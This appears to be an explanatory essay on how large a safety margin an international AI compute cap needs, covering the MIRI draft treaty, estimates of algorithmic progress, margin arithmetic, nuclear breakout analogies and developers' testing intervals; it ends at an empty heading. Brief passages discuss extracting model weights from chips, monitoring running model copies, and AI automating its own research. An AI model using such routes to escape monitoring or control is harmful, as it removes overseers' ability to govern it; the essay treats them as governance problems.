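# How large a compute cap's safety margin must be, given the time it takes to detect danger and revise the cap

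## Compute caps and the algorithmic progress that erodes them

A compute cap is a limit, set by law or international agreement, on the amount of computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on its training data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More training compute has generally produced more capable models, so people who want to hold AI below some level of capability have proposed limiting it.

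Developers find better methods and better data every year, which let them reach a given capability with less computation. A cap that kept dangerous models out of reach when states signed it may fail to do so three years later, even if nobody has broken it. How soon it fails depends on how far the parties set it below the amount of computation needed to build a dangerous model, and on how fast methods improve.

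### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a full treaty of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

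Their draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are monitored. The developer must report the run in advance, hand over the code, give inspectors access to the data, wait for written approval, and stop if the coalition's technical body orders a pause. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. These models stay in use even if their training exceeded the cap, as it had for between 50 and 100 models by mid-2025. The technical body may grant exemptions for technologies such as medical tools and self-driving cars, and may change the thresholds.

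A training run of 10^24 FLOP cost around a million dollars in 2025. Sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal under a 10^24 cap. Existing law is much looser. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP but does not forbid them.

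### Why proposals cap compute and not capability

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a treaty limiting capability itself would have been preferable, but nobody can tell with confidence what a model will be able to do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the practical reasons why containment is difficult. Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model spread over many chips, and states cannot prove to one another that every copy is gone. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can also run on a few.

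A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, and outsiders can check the estimate because large runs need many specialised chips and draw a great deal of power. A company is also less likely to cross a compute limit by accident than a capability limit.

Compute is a rough proxy for capability, though. A model trained with better data and algorithms can outperform one trained with more compute. A training total also poorly captures gains made after the main training stage or by letting a finished model run longer on each problem. The draft resolves one of the ambiguities in counting operations by requiring developers to count either the equivalent operations in a standard 16-bit number format or the operations they actually performed, whichever is higher.

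### The danger level and the margin

Whether a cap at 10^24 FLOP protects anyone depends on the danger level, which the drafters could not specify. The danger level is the least training compute with which someone could train a model of unacceptable capability, using the methods available at the time. The margin is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between the cap and the danger level. If the danger level were 10^26 FLOP, a cap at 10^24 would have a margin of two orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress reduces the margin by lowering the danger level.

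Nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous. MIRI says so plainly and explains why scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, do not help. These laws, which Kaplan and colleagues documented in 2020, relate training compute to a statistical measure of how well a model predicts text. No one has a trustworthy way to translate that measure into something like the ability to conduct AI research. The laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly. The drafters therefore call their threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods available before the agreement, is too little to train superintelligence. A commenter on MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough, which is about 27 hours on a single H100. If so, the cap is already four orders of magnitude too high, and inspectors could not enforce one low enough. The commenter gave no calculation, so the figure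 deserves little weight as an estimate, but it shows how widely the guesses vary.

Scher and colleagues did not have the number they needed, so they reasoned from the models they could observe. They judged that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close, since AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. They therefore set the cap below those models. It is half an order of magnitude below DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and further below the largest models of the time. They describe the gap as breathing room and a buffer against algorithmic progress, because they expected any such agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, and by then a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model.

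Ease of enforcement was a reason to set higher limits, because inspectors will notice 100,000 chips more readily than 1,000, but the drafters gave this little weight. They chose the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by mistake, and because models of that size had so far seemed harmless.

Nobody knows how large a safety margin this leaves. The margin is the known gap between the cap and the models of 2025 plus the unknown gap between those models and dangerous ones.

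### How fast the danger level falls

The rate at which it falls is at least open to measurement. Researchers usually state algorithmic progress as a yearly factor. At 3x a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 3.3 × 10^24 a year from now. For a cap expressed in powers of ten, a more convenient unit is the number of years that progress takes to cut the requirement tenfold:

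years per order of magnitude = 1 / log10(yearly factor)

The logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so progress of 3x a year uses up one order of magnitude in 2.1 years.

The 3x figure, which governance papers cite most often, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI. They fitted a statistical model to the size, quantity of training data, date and performance of language models from 2012 to 2023. The study covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5x to 64x, recalculated on updated data. The central figure is a historical estimate, from a period that ended before developers began to train models at length to reason through problems.

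A second estimate rests on a broader measure of capability. Individual benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, soon become too easy to separate new models from one another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

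score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b the steepness with which scores rise, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. With every model on one scale, it becomes possible to compare the compute behind equally capable models of different dates. According to the summary table that Epoch AI published, the main method gave 6x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x across families of models. Two other methods in the same paper gave 10x and 20x.

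The highest figures come from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) by Aaron Scher, a co-author of the MIRI draft. Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025, and the models' scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each capability level, in steps of five points, he selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that level. The median slope was 16x a year. A mean weighted by his judgement of which levels had better data was 57x, which he rounded to 60x.

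Scher's slopes range from about 2x a year at one capability level to about 30,000x at another, and a critic replying to the post took this as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for mediocre algorithms. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16x again and a mean of 44x, and the critic withdrew that point. Other objections remain: later models may owe part of their scores to training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to inference, which this method does not count. Even so, the critic agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress and forecast a fall of roughly 13x over the following year for one capability level. Scher's own overall estimate was 20x, with an 80 per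 cent interval from 2x to 200x.

Ho's article of February 2026 gives the most recent overall judgement. After reviewing the existing estimates and their faults, he put progress at about 10x a year, including post-training (the later stages that refine a pre-trained model), with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x. He warned that the number might change from day to day. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also from February 2026, cites a lower guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3x that Hans Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling prices of open models.

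| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x (1.5x–64x) | 2.1 (5.7–0.55) |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6x (2x–50x) | 1.3 (3.3–0.59) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, author's best guess | 10x (2x–50x) | 1.0 (3.3–0.59) |
| Scher, December 2025, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16x | 0.83 |
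| Scher, December 2025, weighted mean | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60x | 0.56 |

The time algorithmic progress takes to erode a tenfold safety margin falls from about 25 months at the top of the table to under seven at the bottom. The intervals are wide. Each of the first three includes the other two central figures and Scher's median of 16x, but only the first extends to 60x. Developers also publish little about the compute they spend on post-training, which weakens all the estimates.

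### Catch-up and what happens without a stronger model to copy

Part of the spread arises because the studies measured different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly others reach a capability with less compute after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress, by contrast, is how fast better algorithms extend the best capability anyone can reach. Measuring it directly would require knowing what would have happened if, for example, a developer in 2012 had spent a modern amount of compute on 2012 methods.

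Developers who are catching up have help that those at the frontier lack. They can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation, or have the large model write or clean the training data. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. The usual accounting counts only the compute used to train the small model, not the large one, so the saving looks like pure efficiency. Followers also know that the capability can be achieved, and often they know roughly how the leader achieved it.

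How quickly algorithmic progress erodes a cap depends heavily on whether a dangerous model already exists when the cap takes effect. Epoch AI notes in a footnote that distillation lets a developer match existing models with little compute but gives no access to capabilities beyond theirs. If no dangerous model exists yet, nobody has one to copy, and the catch-up rates of 16x to 60x should hold only up to about the level of the best existing models. Up to that level they could persist for years, because the MIRI draft leaves those models in use. Beyond it, reaching a dangerous level would depend on progress at the frontier, which is probably slower, although nobody has measured it cleanly. If states act only after a dangerous model has appeared and others can learn from it, the catch-up rates apply all the way to the dangerous level.

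### Progress under a cap

All these rates come from years in which developers could buy as much compute as they could afford. A cap would change that, and there is some evidence that progress would slow as a result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. Removing important innovations from small models one at a time explained less than a factor of ten, and a survey of the literature explained less than another factor of ten. They found that much of the rest came from innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the run. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from a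 few old ideas that became more useful as compute budgets rose, rather than from a stream of new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been far smaller if compute had not grown.

A cap holds the largest legal run at a fixed size, so it should shut off this source of progress. How much this would slow progress overall is uncertain. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the estimates for real models rely on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data, which Ho thinks account for much of recent progress. He observes that capabilities rose in the year before he wrote even though training compute hardly grew.

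A cap might also slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers without the compute they need for experiments. To test this, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the compute of every model trained for it, and noted the speed of the hardware. Inventing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Nine of the 36 took almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed many chips only briefly.

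Barnett then checked how many of the 36 would have been possible under caps of various sizes. About half would still have been possible if each research effort had been limited to the compute used for GPT-2, a 2019 model, or if each researcher or company had been limited to eight H100s. Both limits are far tighter than any in the MIRI draft, and the draft restricts single runs, whereas Barnett's totals cover all the experiments in a paper.

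The study could understate or overstate how much a compute cap would slow research. Barnett could not count the compute used in failed experiments, or in later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models, so research needs more compute than his figures suggest. Ideas that look good at small scale often disappoint at large scale. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly and turn to ideas that suit small budgets. He also counted innovations without weighting them by their contribution to progress, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress. The compute behind a typical innovation has grown by about 2.5x a year, which would bring the median to 10^24 FLOP by 2028. At that point, a limit on researchers' total compute, set at the level of MIRI's cap, might begin to constrain their work.

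A cap alone would probably let much of the algorithmic progress continue, so the MIRI draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues have three worries. First, if the computation needed falls threefold each year, so does the size of the chip cluster that inspectors must watch, until consumer computers are powerful enough to be dangerous. Second, progress can jump. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, close to two years of average progress, and another such jump might come with little warning. Third, some approach other than today's deep learning might need far less computation. The draft would therefore ban research aimed at more capable general AI. It would also limit runs in the monitored band to techniques on an approved list, so that an unfamiliar method in a declared run would be evidence of forbidden work.

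Barnett thinks governments would need some restriction of this sort to restrain AI for more than a few months. Enforcement would depend on few people being able to do the research. The drafters estimate that thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, can. Enforcement would weaken badly if AI systems learned to do the research themselves. Nobody knows how much a ban would slow progress, because no state has tried one and every rate in the table comes from a period of unrestricted research.

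## Calculating the margin that a given delay uses up

A cap's margin must last long enough for states to notice that the danger level has fallen, agree on a lower cap and bring it into force.

### The basic formula

Let g be the number of orders of magnitude by which algorithmic progress lowers the danger level each year. It is the logarithm of the yearly factor, so progress of 6x a year, one of the middle estimates, gives g = log10(6) = 0.78. If the margin is m₀ on the day the parties set the cap, then after t years it is

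m(t) = m₀ − g t

Let T be the response time in years. The cap is still safe when its replacement arrives only if

m₀ ≥ g T

With progress of 6x a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude, and a response time of three years, the margin must be at least 0.78 × 3 = 2.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP to last that long, the danger level must start at about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP or higher. A margin of two orders of magnitude lasts 2 / 0.78 = 2.6 years.

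The response time is the total length of five stages. The durations in this table are invented and add up to the three years in the example.

| Stage | What has to happen | Months | Orders of magnitude used at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone finds evidence that less compute now yields dangerous capability | 6 | 0.39 |
| Assessment | Experts whom the parties trust agree on what the evidence means | 9 | 0.58 |
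| Decision | The parties agree on a lower number | 6 | 0.39 |
| Entry into force | The lower number becomes binding | 12 | 0.78 |
| Compliance | Developers stop or shrink their runs, and inspectors confirm it | 3 | 0.19 |

If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of six each year, it falls by about 14 per cent during each month of delay, whether laboratories spend that month running tests or parliaments spend it ratifying a revised cap.

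The parties also have to renew the margin when they revise the cap. If they started with a margin of exactly 2.3 orders of magnitude, the danger level has fallen to the old cap of 10^24 FLOP by the end of the third year. If the next response will also take three years, the new cap must be 216 times lower, at 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below 10^22 FLOP, the threshold under which the MIRI draft leaves training unrestricted. The cap after that would be about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in six hours.

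### Reviews at fixed intervals

Suppose the parties review the cap every R years and need P years after each review to bring a new number into force. If a discovery comes the day after a review, they wait almost R years for the next review and then P years for the procedure, so the worst delay is R + P. With a review every two years and a one-year procedure, the worst delay is three years and the average is two. A negotiator who planned for the average would therefore underestimate the worst delay by a year.

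Sizing the margin for the average delay would be a mistake, because under steady progress the worst case occurs in every cycle. A cap based on one review stays in force until the next review produces a new cap, so on its last day it rests on evidence R + P years old. At 6x a year, a margin sized for the average delay would be 1.6 orders of magnitude and would run out a year before each revision.

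More frequent reviews reduce the margin needed, but only up to a point. Moving from a review every two years to one every six months cuts the worst-case delay from three years to eighteen months and reduces the margin by 1.2 orders of magnitude. Monthly reviews would reduce it by only another 0.3, because the one-year procedure would then account for nearly all of the delay.

### Progress that speeds up during the delay

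The formula assumes that g stays constant. If g changes, the margin used is the area under a graph of g against time. Suppose g rises steadily from 0.78 to 1.56 over the three years, so that progress goes from 6x a year to 36x. The average is 1.17, so the margin needed is 3.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 3,200) instead of 2.3 (a factor of 216).

If the growth rate rises steadily by a each year, the margin needed increases by ½aT², so the extra margin grows with the square of the delay T. In this example a is 0.26, and the extra margin is 0.13 orders of magnitude for a one-year delay, 1.2 for three years and 4.7 for six. A slow procedure that looks tolerable at today's rate may need far too large a margin if the rate is rising.

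The most obvious cause of such an acceleration would be AI systems that do AI research. A cap on training might not prevent this because, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window*, a model able to automate research could drive rapid algorithmic progress merely by running, without another large training run. Progress might instead slow once a cap limits the size of experiments. If g fell steadily by half over the three years, the margin needed would be 1.75 orders of magnitude. The parties would have to choose a margin before they knew whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

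### Allowing for uncertainty

Shops and factories face a similar problem when they decide how low to let stock run before ordering more. A shop that sells ten lamps a day and waits five days for a delivery will sell about 50 in the meantime. If it reorders when 50 are left, it will run out about half the time, because sales may be higher than expected or the delivery late, so it reorders somewhat earlier. The stock level that triggers the order, called the reorder point, is the expected use during the delay plus a reserve called the safety stock.

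For a compute cap, the expected use is gT. To find the reserve, suppose the estimate of g is wrong by a small amount δg and the estimate of T by δT. The margin used is then (g + δg)(T + δT). This differs from gT by roughly

T δg + g δT

if one ignores the product of the two errors. If the errors are independent, with standard deviations s_g and s_T, the standard deviation of the margin used is approximately

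s_m = √(T² s_g² + g² s_T²)

and the margin needed is

m₀ ≥ g T + z s_m

The number z depends on how much risk the parties accept. If the errors follow a normal curve, z = 1.64 gives enough margin in 95 per cent of cases.

If progress is 6x a year with s_g = 0.3, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true rate lies between 3x and 12x. If the response takes three years, give or take one, then s_m is 1.2 and the reserve is 2.0. The reserve raises the margin needed from 2.3 to 4.3 orders of magnitude, so the full margin is a factor of nearly 20,000. The assumed spread in g is modest compared with Ho's 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.55.

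The part of the reserve that covers a persistent error in g grows in proportion to T, so a long delay is worse for a compute cap than for a shop. The shop's daily sales vary more or less independently, so good days offset bad ones, and a delivery time four times as long only doubles the uncertainty in total sales. A persistent error in g does not cancel out. If the true rate is 12x a year and the parties believed it was 6x, they lose an extra 0.3 orders of magnitude of margin every year, which comes to 0.9 after three years and 3.0 after ten. Independent yearly errors of the same size would typically add up to only 0.5 after three years and 0.95 after ten.

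The formula probably understates the reserve. A treaty procedure cannot take less than zero time, but it can take a decade or stall altogether, and a normal distribution understates the probability of such long delays. The errors in g and T may also be correlated, for instance if rapid progress gives experts more to argue about and so lengthens the assessment. A correlation of 0.5 raises the margin needed in the example from 4.3 to 4.7.

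The parties to a cap also do not know how much margin they started with, because they do not know the danger level, whereas a shopkeeper can count the lamps on the shelf. If their estimate of the danger level has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the margin they should aim for in the original example, without the correlation, is 4.9. Acting faster does not reduce this part of the uncertainty.

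### Sudden advances

Some discoveries save a great deal of compute all at once. If one of them lowers the danger level by J orders of magnitude, the margin needed is gT + J.

In these units, the transformer's sevenfold saving is a J of 0.86. Suppose an advance of that size arrives just after the parties have set a cap with a margin of 2.3. They have 1.5 left, which lasts 1.9 years at 6x a year, so a three-year response comes more than a year too late. A thousandfold saving would use up the whole margin on the day developers learned of it. Anyone could then train a dangerous model without breaking the rules, and the next review would come too late to prevent it.

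A quicker procedure makes a large advance less likely to arrive during the response, but if one does, the parties need the same J however fast they act. If large advances arrive once a decade on average, the chance of at least one is 26 per cent during a three-year response and about 10 per cent during a one-year response.

We can only speculate about how large J could be. Barnett places new methods on a spectrum from ordinary improvement to a new paradigm that needs so little compute that training thresholds become useless. His spectrum includes inference scaling, in which developers get more from a finished model by letting it run longer on each problem. If enough running time can make a modest model dangerous, the danger level falls even without any improvement in training. However, this might take so much compute that it could happen only in large data centres, which inspectors would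 already be watching.

### Models that outlast the cap they were trained under

A compute cap that comes three months late may fail completely, whereas with many kinds of pollution the damage from a late limit is roughly proportional to the delay. In the basic example, the danger level would have fallen 0.19 orders of magnitude below the old cap by the time the new cap took effect. During those three months, anyone with about a million dollars could legally train a dangerous model, which would still exist after the cap was lowered. The old cap must therefore prevent dangerous runs until the new one takes effect.

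States cannot rely on deleting such a model, because they cannot prove to one another that every copy is gone. Barnett notes that the parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Tamper-proof logs would not provide that proof, because someone could still extract the parameters by measuring the physical behaviour of the chips. The developer is better placed to do this than any outside thief, and may have strong reasons to. If states began surveillance only after discovering the danger, someone might already have taken a copy.

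States would then have to control the use of the model, which is much harder than controlling training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that monitors would need to know about every running copy and watch what it did. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep a model's parameters locked inside a closely monitored data centre. This could work for a model that had never left the data centre, but not for one whose parameters were already public.

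This argument also affects where the danger level lies. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm itself, if it can substantially help to build one that does, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model trained on the last day of the old cap will still exist years later, when people know better ways to modify it. If those later methods add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute, the margin needs another 0.7 orders of magnitude, which brings the margin in the basic example to 3.0. The MIRI draft's separate limit on further training of existing models would prevent some of this improvement, but not the part that comes from better ways of running them.

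Barnett argues that developers and governments cannot see danger thresholds in advance and may recognise one only after passing it, so they could not count on an overshoot being small. A small overshoot might do little harm, since the danger level is unlikely to be a sharp line.

### Detection times in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have long used the same comparison between the time a danger takes to develop and the time needed to catch it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its inspectors start from the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary gives estimates of these times and goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

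| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Under the agency's rule, detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency also assumed that a state already had conversion plants, had tested the process, and had the rest of the bomb ready. The equivalent for a compute cap would be to assume that developers already have the best methods anyone knows of, including unpublished ones. The agency relaxed the goals for states in which it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

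Even so, the goals fall short of what a compute cap would need. A state holding plutonium metal could finish a bomb's core about three weeks before the one-month goal requires detection. The goals also cover only detection and leave no time for a response. They may still deter a state that fears exposure, but deterrence doesn't stop algorithmic progress, which reduces a cap's safety margin even when every party obeys the cap.

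### The one-year breakout time

Response time also mattered in the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme. In *Examining Nuclear Negotiations*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kahl (2013) described the danger as Iran producing material for a bomb before other states could detect the attempt and stop it. He wanted an agreement that lengthened the time Iran would need to produce the material and shortened the time inspectors would need to detect the attempt, backed by a credible threat to act. For a compute cap, lengthening Iran's time corresponds to a larger margin or slower algorithmic progress, and shortening the inspectors' time corresponds to a smaller T.

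Negotiators expressed the first of these as breakout time, the time Iran would need to acquire enough material for one weapon, which corresponds to m₀/g, the number of years a margin lasts. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, which set out the framework reached in April 2015, put breakout time at two to three months and said it would rise to at least a year for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and its stock of low-enriched uranium from 10,000 kilograms to 300. In Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015), Barack Obama said the purpose was to give the United States more than a year to respond if Iran threw out the inspectors and went for a bomb. The year covered only the production of material. A senior official quoted in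 the Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015) said that building a weapon would take longer still, which gave the deal some extra margin.

Outsiders could check the arithmetic. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, did so in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written during the talks. Enriching natural uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and each of Iran's basic centrifuges could do at most one unit a year. The 9,000 machines then running would have needed six to seven months, or three months if they started with uranium that Iran had already partly enriched.

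Heinonen argued that breakout time has to cover both detection and action. If Iran cheated openly, he expected inspectors to notice within about two weeks and the agency's board to act in another one or two. If Iran cheated secretly, laboratory analysis of environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round at least one more. He thought this would leave only three or four months to act.

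In *The Iran Time Bomb*, a newspaper article that the research centre Derasat reposted, Heinonen, former CIA director Hayden and Iran specialist Takeyh also argued that even a year might be too short. American intelligence agencies might take months to be sure a violation was real. Inspectors would then negotiate for access, which could take months more, and the UN Security Council would need at least a few months to agree on sanctions. Sanctions would then take time to hurt. They also expected Iran to cheat in small steps, none of them serious enough to force a decision. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing had concluded that a year's warning would probably leave only military options.

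The negotiators chose to shorten the decision stage. Obama said they were designing the return of sanctions so that no single member of the Security Council could block it. Removing a veto would also help a compute cap, because it can save as much margin as a better early-warning system.

More efficient centrifuges were the Iranian programme's equivalent of algorithmic progress. Heinonen cited estimates that advanced centrifuges would be ten to twenty times as efficient as the basic ones, a gain of 1.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. Using the same number of machines, a tenfold gain would cut a breakout time of one year to about five weeks. The deal therefore restricted centrifuge research and kept the advanced machines from enriching uranium for ten years. Obama conceded that the breakout time might shrink almost to nothing some years after that period.

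Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, shrank sooner, after the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and Iran later expanded its programme. The Arms Control Association (2024) estimated that breakout time was about a week by early 2024. The International Crisis Group quoted an American diplomat who had warned that breakout time was approaching the margin of error, since inspectors visited only about once a week. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that US officials had warned the programme was too advanced for a new agreement to restore the original twelve months.

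### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA can set detection goals because it knows roughly how long each conversion takes and that time hardly changes. Its 2022 glossary gives the same conversion times as the 2001 edition. Over those 21 years, progress of 6x a year would cut a compute requirement by more than sixteen orders of magnitude. The agency also has a working figure for how much material is dangerous (8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium), while nobody has a comparable figure for training compute.

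Nuclear material can also be removed from a country. The deal required Iran to cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 per cent, according to the White House, and inspectors could weigh what remained, whereas no inspector can establish how many copies of an AI model exist. Knowledge of how to build better centrifuges is harder to take back than uranium, so in this respect Iran's research programme is a closer parallel to AI than its stockpile is.

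Nuclear safeguards are also built to detect violations, such as missing plutonium or a broken seal. But a compute cap can lose its whole margin while every developer obeys it and every declared run passes inspection. There would be no violation to detect, so the warning would have to come from the models' behaviour.

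## How long it takes to notice danger: evaluations and incidents

In 2023, AI developers began to publish rules for adding safeguards or stopping training once a model showed certain dangerous abilities, so they had to decide how often to test for them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for such abilities, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some of the early policies set a testing interval together with a safety buffer to cover progress between tests.

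### Developers' testing intervals and buffers

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models each time their effective compute rose fourfold, even partway through training, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have needed if nobody had improved the training methods, so halving the compute while doubling the methods' efficiency leaves it unchanged. The three-monthly tests were meant to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

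Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. It made the buffer larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that training could continue while the testers worked. Suppose danger begins at 600 units of effective compute and the tests give a warning from 100 units upwards. A test at 99 units would give no warning, but the next test, at 396, would, and training could then continue to 600. On a fixed set of chips, those last 204 units take about half as long as the first 396, so if the run had already taken two months, the testers would have about a month.

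Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, had a wider interval. The company aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still at least that far from a dangerous level. Because this buffer only equalled the interval between tests, a model could in the worst case reach the dangerous level just as the next test began, leaving no time to run it. A critic pointed out in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* that the interval was an aim and not a commitment.

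OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the shortest interval. OpenAI said it would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The framework set no numerical buffer, but it required staff to report on the risks every month and forecast how they would develop. A compute cap would need a similar rule for breakthroughs, because a sudden drop in the compute needed for a given capability can use up much of the margin between two scheduled tests.

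| Developer | Rise in effective compute between tests | Longest time between tests | Buffer | Time for algorithmic progress alone to produce that rise, at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x | 9 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2x | No fixed limit | No figure | 5 months |
| Google, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6x | 12 months |

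The last column applies under a cap, where the largest legal run stays the same size and only methods improve. These companies were also increasing their compute, so their models would have reached the next test sooner. At 16x a year, Scher's median rate for catch-up, the times in the last column fall to six, three and eight months.

If progress is 6x a year, a sixfold buffer (0.78 orders of magnitude) lasts one year. That may be enough for a company that can stop its own training run on the day it gets a bad result. States that have to negotiate a lower cap and bring it into force would need a far larger one.

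### How the rules changed

Anthropic kept the three-month interval for about a year. According to the history of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024 because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. In the same revision, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but dropped the sixfold buffer, because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to predict how large a buffer should be. It asked instead for informal estimates of how more compute and further research would change a model's abilities. The history lists no change to the interval in the May 2025 version.

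A complete rewrite followed in February 2026. The version in force since July 2026 requires a public Risk Report every three to six months, covering the company's models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. A change just after one report's cut-off date might not be reported for about seven months. In that time, progress of 6x a year uses up 0.45 orders of magnitude of the safety margin.

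Anthropic must publish an analysis sooner when a change is large. It must do so when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The rule does not limit how long Anthropic can take to make that determination.

OpenAI and Google have also moved towards judging models at particular moments. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. Google DeepMind used alert thresholds in the second version of its framework to flag models for assessment and a response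 plan. It published version 3.1 in April 2026. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged this version an improvement but thought it still relied on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

A review before each release suits a company that wants to know whether its next product is safe. It would suit a cap less well, because once people know of a better training method, they need less compute to train a dangerous model, whether or not anyone has a new model to release.

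### How long an evaluation takes

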